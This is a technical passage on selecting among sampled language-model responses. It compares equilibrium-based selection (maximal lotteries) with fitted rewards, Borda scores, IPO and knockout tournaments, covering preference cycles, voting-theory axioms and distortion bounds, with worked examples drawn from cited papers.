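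Some of the remaining cycles look like noise. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate Qwen2.5-Max's judgments, and on average 64.28% of answers were part of a cycle. When they retrained the model without the roughly 20% of training comparisons that conflicted with a consistent ordering, that share dropped to 50.50%, while agreement with human annotators rose slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. If the removed comparisons had captured real cycles in human preferences, agreement should have fallen.

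Yu and colleagues describe cycles that arise when answers are so similar that the judge can barely tell them apart, and cycles that arise when answers have different strengths. As an example of the second kind, suppose A is the most rigorous answer and the least detailed, B is the most detailed and the least vivid, and C is the most vivid and the least rigorous, and each ranks second on its remaining quality. A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

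If no margin in a cycle of near ties exceeds 0.01, always returning any one of its members has a duality gap of at most 0.02, so computing the mixture gains very little. But in a group split evenly among three rankings that form a cycle, every single response has a gap of 1/3, and only a mixture removes it. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to overall inconsistency scores often matter least for recovering a human ranking. This suggests that near ties are common, although the 73.8% figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of cycle in the remaining samples.

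### Human comparisons

Human votes would settle the question, but the usual datasets include too few responses per prompt. The AlpacaEval annotations, for instance, cover about 650 prompts with four annotators each, but compare only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Collecting enough votes would also be expensive. Distinguishing a margin of 0.05 from a tie takes about 400 votes, so checking one response against 63 others would take about 25,000 votes for a single prompt.

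*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead constructs cycles from existing ratings. It uses the UltraFeedback dataset, which has separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and selects three responses that form a cycle when the quality being compared changes from one pair to the next. This gave four sets of 216 to 363 examples. The examples show that real responses have the conflicting strengths a cycle needs, but they don't measure how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

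Large collections of human votes do exist for comparing whole models. Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed the equilibrium from votes on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. The equilibrium put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But averaging over many prompts tends to hide cycles. Using GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models, Xu and colleagues found cycles on individual prompts but none after averaging its verdicts over all prompts.

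Pooling can also hide disagreement between groups of people. When Khalaf and colleagues divided the LMArena votes by the language of the prompt, some majorities reversed. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups drawn at random had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. A clear overall winner can therefore lose within a group, and the mix of voters affects whether there is a winner.

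## How equilibrium selection differs from picking the highest reward

When a sample contains a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium returns it. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons can score a different response highest, as can the Borda count. A knockout tournament also returns the Condorcet winner, but when there is none, its result depends on which responses are compared first.

### When the rules agree

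Suppose win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula and a single response y* has the highest reward. Then choosing by reward, by Borda score or by equilibrium gives the same response, y*. The formula gives y* a win probability above 1/2 against every other response, so y* is a Condorcet winner and therefore the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues also prove. Its Borda score is the highest because, compared with any other response y, y* has a higher win probability against every third response, and it beats y more than half the time.

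The two methods can disagree when choosing between policies, as in training, where a model may be unable to put all its probability on the best response. Munos and colleagues note that maximizing reward can then conflict with maximizing the chance of winning, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. For example, suppose a steady policy always returns a response with reward 1, while an erratic policy returns a response with reward 5 40% of the time and one with reward −1 otherwise. The erratic policy has the higher average reward, at 1.4, but beats the steady policy only 46% of the time, because a very large lead in reward raises the average much more than the win probability.

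### When a reward can match the majorities

The Bradley-Terry model requires rewards to match exact win probabilities, but for choosing a response it is enough that r(y) > r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, such rewards exist if and only if there is no preference cycle.

If the preferences contain a cycle of any length, no rewards can match them, because some response would need a higher reward than itself, as with a, b and c. If there is no cycle, matching rewards exist. To find them, we start at any response, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. This walk never returns to an earlier response, so it has to stop at one that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, that response beats all the others. We give it the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Every response then beats all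 those with lower rewards.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose the shortest cycle had more than three responses. If its third response beat its first, the first three would form a shorter cycle. If the first beat the third, skipping the second would leave a shorter cycle. Either case contradicts the assumption. Counting how many others each response beats is even quicker, because there is no cycle exactly when all these counts are different.

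Cycles are nearly unavoidable among 64 responses, so a reward will rarely match every majority in a sample that large. This matters little if the cycles involve only lower-ranked responses, since a reward could still put the Condorcet winner first. But a fitted Bradley-Terry reward may not do so, even when there are no cycles. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank u over v over w, and the other three rank w over u over v. Response w is the Condorcet winner because three labelers prefer it to each of the others. But all five prefer u to v, which gives u a Borda score of 0.7 against 0.6 for w, and the fitted reward is highest for u.

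### Fitting a reward to the three-way cycle

The fitted reward follows the Borda score whenever people compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted win probabilities have the same total as its observed ones:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ P(y ≻ y'),

where both sums run over the other candidates y'. If the predicted total were too low, raising r(y) would make the observed choices more likely. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must rank the responses by Borda score.

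In the running example, the Borda scores are 0.35 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.60 for c. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set r(c) to 0, which gives fitted rewards of about −0.69 for a and −0.14 for b. With these rewards, the model predicts that a beats b 37% of the time, b beats c 47% of the time and c beats a 67% of the time. The true figures are 60%, 70% and 90%, so the model gets the majorities for a against b and b against c backwards. Best-of-N with this reward would always return c, which loses to b 70% of the time, while the equilibrium returns c only one time in seven.

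When d joins the sample, the equilibrium always returns d, but Borda still selects c, by 0.56 to 0.52. Most of c's advantage comes from beating a 90% of the time. Candidate c is the better choice against a randomly chosen other candidate, but d is better against the strongest rival, because d wins 52% of the time against any rival while c wins only 30% of the time against its strongest.

How often people compare each pair can change which response gets the highest fitted reward. Suppose the data for a, b and c contain no comparisons between c and a. The fit then reproduces the other two win probabilities exactly and gives a the highest reward. If the data lack comparisons between a and b, b gets the highest reward, and if they lack comparisons between b and c, c does. Munos and colleagues note more generally that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses, because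 it measures each response against the others in the data. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with enough data its estimates do not depend on how often each pair appears. With limited data, it will also be less accurate on rare pairs.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects divided opinion better. They describe three groups of people, each with a firm preference within one pair of responses and none within the other two pairs. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium returns each response a third of the time. If the first group shrinks by one percentage point and the others grow by half a point each, response 1 has the highest reward. If the first group instead grows by a point, response 2 does. The equilibrium barely changes. In the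 first case, it returns responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.338, 0.338 and 0.323. Returning the highest-reward response always produces a jump when the two highest rewards cross, whereas the equilibrium jumps only in special cases, such as when two leading responses tie.

### Scoring against a fixed opponent

Another option is to skip the reward and maximize the win probability against some chosen policy μ. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose this as identity preference optimization (IPO). The objective is

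max over π of P(π ≻ μ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy returns the response with the highest

P(y ≻ μ) = Σ μ(y') P(y ≻ y').

This is a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often μ returns it. If μ returns every candidate equally often, the ranking is the ordinary Borda ranking.

A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pairs drawn from μ gives the same ranking, because the best-fit condition weights each opponent by μ(y'). IPO differs in how far it moves toward the top response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives that average some increasing function of the win probability. If that function is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and Bradley-Terry holds, the result is ordinary reward maximization, because the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y'). Raising the win probability from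 99% to 99.9% then counts slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO uses the probability itself, so the same gains count as 0.009 and 0.4.

The difference matters most when the data are sparse. If people prefer y to y' 80% of the time, y has a 51% chance of winning all of the first three comparisons. If it does, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never returns y', however large the penalty. Under IPO, with β = 1 and both μ and the reference model split evenly between the two responses, the best policy would still return y' 38% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that separately trained reward models usually avoid the problem in practice, because developers regularize them, which keeps their rewards finite.

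IPO's choice still depends on the opponent. In the running example, the best reply is c against a policy that always returns a, a against one that always returns b, and b against one that always returns c. If Bradley-Terry held, the response with the highest reward would be the best reply to every opponent. A fixed opponent makes sense when there is an obvious one to improve on, such as the model people already use. Otherwise the choice of μ is arbitrary and can determine the result.

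The equilibrium avoids that choice by making the opponent the answer itself. No response is a better reply to the mixture (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) than the mixture itself. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, make the same change in training. Ordinary IPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, and its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β). Their version draws new pairs from the model being trained, and the optimum has to satisfy

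π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

with π on both sides. They prove that this is the equilibrium of a preference game in which both players pay the KL penalty.

The consensus game (Jacob et al., 2023) also selects answers by computing an equilibrium, but its players are a generator and a discriminator, which are rewarded for agreeing on whether an answer is correct rather than for winning comparisons.

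### Knockouts and counting wins

A tournament can select a response without averaging win probabilities. The simplest version is sequential. It compares two responses, keeps the winner, and compares it with the next response until none are left. A knockout pairs up the responses, drops the losers and repeats. Both need one comparison fewer than the number of responses, because each comparison eliminates one response. The most-wins rule, which voting theorists call Copeland's rule, compares every pair and returns the response that beats the most others.

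All three return a Condorcet winner if there is one, because it never loses a match when each match goes to the response with a win probability above 1/2. If one randomly chosen person decided each match instead, a response that beats every other 52% of the time would win all six rounds of a 64-response knockout only 2% of the time.

The winner of a knockout is not necessarily a Condorcet winner, but checking takes few extra comparisons. With 64 responses, the knockout uses 63 comparisons and its winner has beaten six others, so 57 more comparisons show whether it beats the rest. The total is 120, compared with 2,016 for the whole matrix. If the winner beats every other response, it is the equilibrium and the remaining comparisons are unnecessary. If it doesn't, there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the knockout.

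If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the winner of a knockout tournament depends on the bracket. One response skips the first round, and that response always wins. For example, if a and b meet first, a wins and then loses to c. In a sequential comparison, the last response to enter wins for the same reason. Drawing the bracket at random therefore returns each response a third of the time. That uniform mixture is closer to equilibrium than any single response, but it doesn't reflect the preference margins, which determine the equilibrium weights.

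| Rule | Judgments for 64 responses | Choice among a, b and c | Choice after adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted reward | 64 scores | c | c |
| Highest Borda score | 2,016 comparisons | c | c |
| Knockout | 63 comparisons | whichever skips the first round | d |
| Most wins | 2,016 comparisons | three-way tie | d |
| Equilibrium | 2,016 comparisons | a 2/7, b 4/7, c 1/7 | d |

A knockout can also return a response that the equilibrium never uses. Suppose d is replaced by e, which beats a and c 80% of the time each and loses to b 75% of the time. If a meets b and c meets e in the first round, e wins the knockout. In the other two brackets, b wins. The equilibrium gives e no weight, and always returning e has a duality gap of 0.5.

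### Tournaments on problems with right answers

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested knockout tournaments among eight candidate solutions. Five judges, all prompted language models, vote on each match. Each judge compares the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and reads them in both orders. Across five sets of problems and three models generating the solutions, the method had the best result in 14 of 15 cases. It was compared with returning the most common answer, returning the solution with the highest reward, and having the same judges approve or reject each solution separately.

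These are some results for solutions generated by GPT-5.2, as percentages of problems solved. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 68.0 | 30.1 | 58.3 |
| Most approvals from aspect judges | 78.0 | 36.6 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, five votes from a general judge | 69.3 | 31.2 | 61.7 |
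| Knockout, votes from five aspect judges | 82.7 | 39.8 | 70.0 |

The reward model had 8 billion parameters, while the judges were copies of GPT-5-mini, so the gap between the top and bottom rows does not isolate the effect of comparing solutions. Approvals are a fairer baseline because they use the same judges and aspects. Comparing solutions scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than approvals, although the 95% interval for HMMT includes zero. But a knockout whose judge was asked only which solution was better did worse than approvals on both mathematics sets, so the questions put to the judge mattered at least as much as whether it compared solutions or assessed them one at a time.

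Accuracy on the chess task varied little with the bracket, ranging from 68.7% to 71.3% over five random brackets per problem. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct candidates, so if an unlucky draw eliminated one, others remained. They also found that individual judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples. This doesn't rule out cycles in the match results, because a vote among judges can be cyclic even when every judge's preferences are transitive.

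More comparisons did help. On the chess task, Guan and Du ran all 28 comparisons per problem, and the most-wins rule reached 75.7%, compared with 70% for the knockout, which used seven comparisons. At least one of the eight candidates was correct on 80% of problems, so counting wins closed more than half of the gap between the knockout and that upper limit. Eliminating each solution only after two losses reached 72.3% and took about twice as many matches as the knockout.

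Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove a guarantee for the most-wins rule when every response is either acceptable or not. If at least one candidate is acceptable, and the judge is right about every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response, the response with the most wins is acceptable. If B candidates are unacceptable, each acceptable one beats all of them and has at least B wins, while each unacceptable one can beat only the other B − 1. The guarantee holds however the judge decides between two acceptable responses or two unacceptable ones, even if those verdicts form cycles.

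A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons and has the same guarantee, because only an acceptable response can eliminate another acceptable one. The equilibrium also has this guarantee, since the top tier contains only acceptable responses. The Borda score lacks it, and would select c even if d were the only acceptable response among a, b, c and d.

The guarantee requires a very accurate judge. Suppose the reference model produces an acceptable response one time in ten, and the selected response should be acceptable 95% of the time. The theorem then requires 37 samples, and at most about one in 27,000 random pairs can be a mixed pair that the judge gets wrong. In Guan and Du's experiments, the vote chose the wrong solution in 8% to 22% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. The theorem is conservative because it counts any such error as a failure, but in practice a correct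 solution can lose a match and still have the most wins.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that a comparison rule can be easier to learn than a reward. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses: a clarifying question, which is always acceptable, and a guess, which is acceptable on some prompts with no pattern. Training data then can't show whether the guess is acceptable on a new prompt. A learned yes-or-no reward may rate both responses acceptable, and selecting by that reward may return the guess, while a comparison rule only has to rank the question above the guess. A graded reward that scored the question slightly higher would also work here, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open how far graded rewards can solve the problem in general.

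### What rewards do better

The clearest advantage of a reward is that it takes less computation. Adding one response to a sample of 64 requires one more score from a reward model, but 64 more comparisons for the preference matrix. A knockout needs only one more comparison, but each comparison involves reading two responses, usually in both orders. Guan and Du estimate that their knockout uses up to about four times as many input tokens as approving each solution separately. A knockout is also slower, because each round has to wait for the one before, whereas all the scores can be computed at once.

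Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, also criticize pairwise methods for scaling badly as the number of samples grows. They instead have a reasoning model read all N solutions together and select one, and they report that this outperformed existing scoring methods on mathematics problems. The model can still compare solutions side by side, but it outputs only a choice, not the win probabilities needed to compute an equilibrium.

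A system could also use reward scores to decide how much to sample, either by continuing until a response passes a threshold or by drawing more samples for prompts where every score is low. An equilibrium doesn't show whether any response is good, because every sample has one, even if all its responses are bad. However, rewards learned from comparisons alone are not on a common scale across prompts. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves their win probabilities against each other unchanged, so a threshold that works across prompts needs other evidence, such as direct ratings.

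A fitted reward also takes the size of each win into account, which is why it can prefer c. Once d beats every other response, the equilibrium is the same whether d wins 52% of the time or 99%. Using the size of a win is an advantage if a larger majority shows that people care more, but it may show only that more people agree. If 51% of people like a response slightly better and 49% find it offensive, it still wins 51% of comparisons, so neither a preference matrix nor a reward fitted to it would reflect the offense.

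Both approaches are vulnerable to errors in the judge. Hosseini and colleagues note that with Best-of-N, the estimated reward of the selected response keeps rising as N grows, while its actual quality can fall, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates. Similarly, if a preference model mistakenly favors one response over all the others, that response is a Condorcet winner in the estimated matrix, and the equilibrium always selects it.

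## The equilibrium as a voting rule: what it guarantees and what it ignores

If we treat the responses as options on a ballot and the people whose preferences determine the win probabilities as voters, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, so whatever voting theorists have proved about maximal lotteries applies to it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for language models and allows for people who are indifferent between two responses. An indifferent person counts as half a vote for each response, which matches the average in the data if such people choose at random.

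### The Smith set

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always returns it. If there isn't, the lottery only returns responses from the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set whose members each beat every response outside it. When no two responses tie, the Smith set is the top tier of the preference matrix.

A prompt may have no single response that beats every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize the French Revolution, where each summary in a set of good ones might beat every summary outside the set. They consider any response from that set adequate.

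A Smith set can include a response that everyone thinks is worse than another. Suppose voters split evenly among the three rankings that form a cycle, and the sample also contains a copy of c with a typo, which everyone ranks just below c. Two-thirds of the voters prefer the flawed copy to a, because they prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c, c beats its flawed copy, and the copy beats a, which puts all four in the Smith set. But the equilibrium never returns the flawed copy. It returns a, b and c a third of the time each, and the copy wins only a third of the time against that mixture. In general, if everyone prefers one response to another, the worse one wins less often against any mixture, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

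### Copies of the same response

Suppose the model produces b more than once. The copies tie with each other and have the same win probabilities against a and c, yet the Borda scores change:

| Copies of b in the sample | Borda score of a | Borda score of each b | Borda score of c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | c |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | b |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 | a |

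Adding a second copy of b moves the choice from c to b. With six copies, the choice is a, which loses to c 90% of the time. The preferences haven't changed, but each copy adds an opponent that a usually beats and c usually loses to. A reward fitted to the same number of comparisons for every pair would change in the same way.

In all three cases, the equilibrium puts a total weight of 4/7 on b, 2/7 on a and 1/7 on c. The copies can share the 4/7 in any way, because a and c win just as often against several copies as against a single b with the same total weight.

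This matters for sampled responses because a language model repeats its most likely answers. A batch of 64 may contain one answer in dozens of slightly different wordings. Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but deleting paraphrases requires a rule for how similar two texts must be. The equilibrium doesn't require such a rule, because if a paraphrase's win probabilities are all within ε of b's, it wins at most 1/2 + ε of the time against the old mixture. The old mixture's duality gap is therefore at most 2ε.

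Sensitivity to copies is sometimes appropriate. When the candidates are sampled from the reference model, a Borda score estimates how often a response beats another sample from that model, so common answers should count more. But if the goal is to find the answer people prefer, the result shouldn't depend on how many times the model generated each answer.

### What singles out this rule

Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions, given some background requirements such as continuity.

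Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. The equilibrium satisfies this because a win probability in the combined group is a weighted average of the win probabilities in the two groups. A lottery that wins at least half the time in both groups therefore also does so in the combined group.

Composition-consistency extends the guarantee about copies to variants that voters can tell apart, provided each other response does equally well against all the variants. Together the variants must get the weight that one of them would get without the others, and the rule must divide that weight as it would if they were the only candidates. For example, if 51% of people prefer b to a reworded b', then b gets the whole 4/7.

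No deterministic rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and returns that voter's first choice, satisfies population-consistency. It fails composition-consistency because it divides probability among variants using only the voters who rank one of them first. Brandl and Brandt extend the theorem from shares of an electorate to a finite number of voters. They also show that the theorem requires an infinite set of possible options, because other rules can satisfy both conditions when the set is finite.

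The theorem is a reason to use the equilibrium only if both conditions are desirable. Composition-consistency is easy to justify for sampled responses. Population-consistency matters mainly when a developer pools comparisons from several groups of annotators and doesn't want the pooling to overturn a choice the groups agree on.

### Three colors and a small language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested some of these properties on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The prompt was a request for a favorite color, and simulated voters supplied 2,048 comparisons. The researchers trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to the comparisons and then trains the model to maximize it. They trained another copy with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, which is designed to approximate the equilibrium.

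| Simulated voters | Answer after RLHF | Answer after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fifths rank red, green, blue; three-fifths rank blue, red, green | red | blue |
| The same voters, with green removed | blue | blue |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | one arbitrary color | each about a third of the time |

In the first two rows, the model gave the listed answer almost every time. The first row has the same rankings as the five-labeler example from Liu and colleagues, in which the fitted reward also failed to rank the Condorcet winner highest. Removing green, which is nobody's first choice, makes RLHF switch to blue.

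The experiment confirms the theory in a very easy setting, with three possible answers and win probabilities taken directly from the simulated votes. The cycle is the weakest test because two features of the self-play run push the model toward equal shares, which are also the equilibrium here. The run included an extra reward for varied output, and a tenth of each training batch was sampled uniformly from the three colors. A cycle with unequal margins would have been more informative.

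Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the result with green as independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property the equilibrium has only in a limited sense. As Brandt notes, a maximal lottery remains maximal after the removal of any option to which it gives zero probability. Removing an option with positive probability can greatly change the probabilities of the others. In the running example, c has a probability of only 1/7, but without c the equilibrium always returns a, and b's probability drops from 4/7 to 0.

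### Other payoffs

The players in the preference game receive the win probability itself. Shi and colleagues ask which guarantees survive if they receive Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) instead, for some function Ψ. Assuming no two responses tie, they find these conditions:

- The solution is always the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below it.
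- It is also always a mixture when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.
- It always stays inside the Smith set if and only if that last relation is an equality.

The second and third results also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Equality means that a win earns exactly as much as the corresponding loss costs, so the game remains symmetric. Many functions qualify, including the log-odds, log(t / (1 − t)). They all keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set, but they can produce quite different mixtures. For the running example the weights are:

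| Payoff for a win probability t | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| log(t / (1 − t)) | 25% | 64% | 12% |
| (t − 1/2)³ | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| 1 for a majority, −1 for a minority | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last payoff isn't continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues show separately that its equilibria also stay inside the Smith set. According to Brandl and Brandt, the cubed margins satisfy composition-consistency but are ruled out because they violate population-consistency, the requirement about merging groups.

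A payoff that meets only the first condition can favor a response that loses to every other candidate. Suppose the payoff is log t, and the fourth response d now wins only 48% of the time against each of a, b and c. Because d loses to all three, the ordinary equilibrium never returns it. With the logarithmic payoff, the first player's best policy is to return d every time, because a heavy defeat lowers the payoff much more than a big win raises it, and d is the only response that never loses heavily.

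Preference models can break the symmetry by accident. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1. When they don't, the solution may leave the Smith set. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by estimating only one of the two probabilities.

### When 51% take everything

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium returns it every time, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near tie like this to argue that neither maximizing a reward nor playing the equilibrium represents the population.

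One alternative is to return each response in proportion to its support, here 51% and 49%. When the Bradley-Terry formula holds, this generalizes to a policy π*(y) proportional to e^(r(y)), which Shi and colleagues call the preference-matching policy. They prove that no reasonable payoff makes this policy the equilibrium.

Their theorem assumes that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities, since under Bradley-Terry that ratio determines the win probability. Each response earns a fixed payoff C against itself. Neither f nor C may depend on the number of responses, n. If the target is to be the only equilibrium, and it gives every response some probability, it must earn the same amount against each response y':

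Σ π*(y) f(π*(y) / π*(y')) + C π*(y') = the same value for all y',

where the sum runs over the responses y other than y'. For this to hold for every target with at least five responses, f has to have the form A log x + B + D/x. The left side then equals a term that doesn't involve y', minus A log π*(y'), plus (C − B + (n − 1)D) π*(y'). It is the same for all y' only if A = 0 and C = B − (n − 1)D. Since C can't change with n, D must also be 0. All payoffs are then equal, and every policy is an equilibrium.

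If the payoffs may depend on n, one solution is to give a player −π*(y') / π*(y) for returning y against a different response y', and n − 1 when the two responses match. This doesn't help in training a language model, where n is the number of all possible responses. With 64 sampled candidates n is known, but a program can then draw a candidate with probability proportional to e^(r(y)) directly, without a game.

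Matching, or returning each response as often as people prefer it, satisfies fewer people on average than always returning the majority's favorite. With a 51–49 split, always returning the favorite gives 51% of people the response they prefer, while matching does so for 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%. With a 70–30 split, the figures are 70% and 58%. The benefit of matching is that the minority sometimes gets the response it prefers. That doesn't seem to justify the loss if each person is in the minority on some prompts and in the majority on others. It looks more worthwhile if the same people are in the minority on every prompt, which the equilibrium does not prevent.

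### Strength of preference

A vote doesn't show how much the voter cares, so a response that 49% of people find offensive can win because the other 51% slightly prefer it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility this can lose. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses response u over response v with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(β(utility of u − utility of v)). A larger β means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons, so the best possible distortion is 1.

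For the equilibrium the distortion is exactly

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If people choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99% of cases, β is about 4.6 and D(β) is about 2.34, so in the worst case the equilibrium achieves about 43% of the best possible average utility.

The proof starts with one person and two responses. If the person has utility u for the first response and v for the second, the margin of the first over the second is at most β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The equilibrium has a margin of at least 0 against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the bound over people and responses therefore gives 0 ≤ U/4 − ℓU*, where U is the equilibrium's average utility and U* is the highest achievable average utility. So U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

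No method can guarantee less distortion for large numbers of responses if each person contributes only one comparison. Suppose 2.3% of people have utility 1 for one response and 0 for all the others, while everyone else has utility 0 for that response and 0.01 for the others. The first response has an average utility 2.34 times that of any other, but at β = 4.6 every pair splits 50–50, so the comparisons don't show the difference.

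RLHF has weaker guarantees. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Policy unrestricted | Policy kept within a set KL divergence of the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D(β), approaching at least β for large β; at most D(β)² | can grow exponentially in β |

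In the restricted case, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that obeys the same restriction. Their bad case for RLHF has three responses, and most comparisons involve the third, which the reference model almost never produces. The reward is fitted mainly to those comparisons, so it can misrepresent the comparison between the first two. The trained model can realistically choose only between those two, so it can settle on a far worse response. If the method of choosing pairs for comparison also favors certain pairings, the distortion has no upper limit. However, the three-response example, where the distortion is exponential, needs comparison data very unlike the reference model's output, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF fares when the two match.

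These results partly answer the objection, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Suppose the 51% gain only 0.1 in utility from the offensive response and the other 49% lose 1. At β = 4.6, the first group chooses the offensive response 61% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so that response wins only 32% of comparisons and the equilibrium rejects it. But the votes reflect strength of preference only because people choose inconsistently. As β grows, a slight preference produces the same vote as a strong one, and D(β) grows without limit.

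A policy with high average utility can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion separately for overlapping groups, such as those defined by age or coffee expertise, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person supplied one simulated comparison, and every policy had to stay near the uniform mixture. For the worst-off group, the equilibrium's distortion averaged 1.28. The uniform mixture did better, at 1.12, because the equilibrium raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. A method that learns a different policy for each combination of groups reached 1.08. The researchers chose the groups by judgment, partly for their unusual tastes, so the gap may be smaller for other groupings. In a test using language-model ratings of six answers to why the sky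 is blue, the uniform mixture did much worse than the equilibrium (1.74 against 1.36) because two of the answers were false.

### Different answers to the same prompt

A mixed equilibrium varies its responses by chance, rather than on purpose as a separate policy for each group would, so two people with the same prompt and tastes may get different responses. That would be hard to defend if the question were whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

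Most language models already sample their responses, so the equilibrium doesn't introduce randomness, and it removes all randomness when there is a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues argue that lotteries are easier to accept when they involve little randomness and when the decision recurs often, as with a group choosing where to have lunch. They cite simulations of elections with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries randomized over fewer than four options on average. Random dictatorship randomizes over all the options in almost every election. Choosing responses to everyday prompts fits their description well, since the stakes are usually low and the choice recurs constantly.

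Where consistency matters, a system can draw one response per prompt and give it to everyone. Before the draw, the expected win rate is still at least half. Afterward, a majority may prefer another response to the one drawn, but in a cycle that is true of every response.

### Mixtures and proportional shares

It is tempting to read a mixed equilibrium as a form of proportional representation, with each response getting the share of people who favor it. It isn't one. Halving the margins of the running example leaves the equilibrium unchanged and makes the matrix achievable with consistent rankings, for example by this group:

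- 30% rank a over b over c;
- 30% rank b over c over a;
- 25% rank c over a over b;
- 15% rank c over b over a.

The equilibrium's weights depend only on the pairwise margins, so the most common first choice need not get the most weight. Response c is the first choice of 40% of the group, more than any other, but the equilibrium returns it 14% of the time. It returns response b, the first choice of 30%, 57% of the time.

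Kim and colleagues formalize proportionality as a requirement that each response's probability be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Maximal lotteries fail for every such fraction, because they give a Condorcet winner all the probability even when some people rank other responses first. The Borda rule fails too. Random dictatorship satisfies the requirement perfectly, and in this group it would return a, b and c 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. It would do only slightly worse than the equilibrium by the equilibrium's own standard, since the strongest opponent, c, would beat it only 53% of the time.

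But random dictatorship can't be computed from win probabilities. The same matrix also fits a group in which 15% rank a over b over c, 30% rank b over c over a, 40% rank c over a over b, and 15% rank b over a over c. In that group, the first-choice shares are 15% for a, 45% for b and 40% for c. The matrix does limit these shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every other, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win probability, which is 30% for a, 45% for b and 40% for c. Kim and colleagues infer from the win probabilities which shares are possible and build a policy that roughly follows those shares, with a setting that shifts it gradually toward the Condorcet winner.

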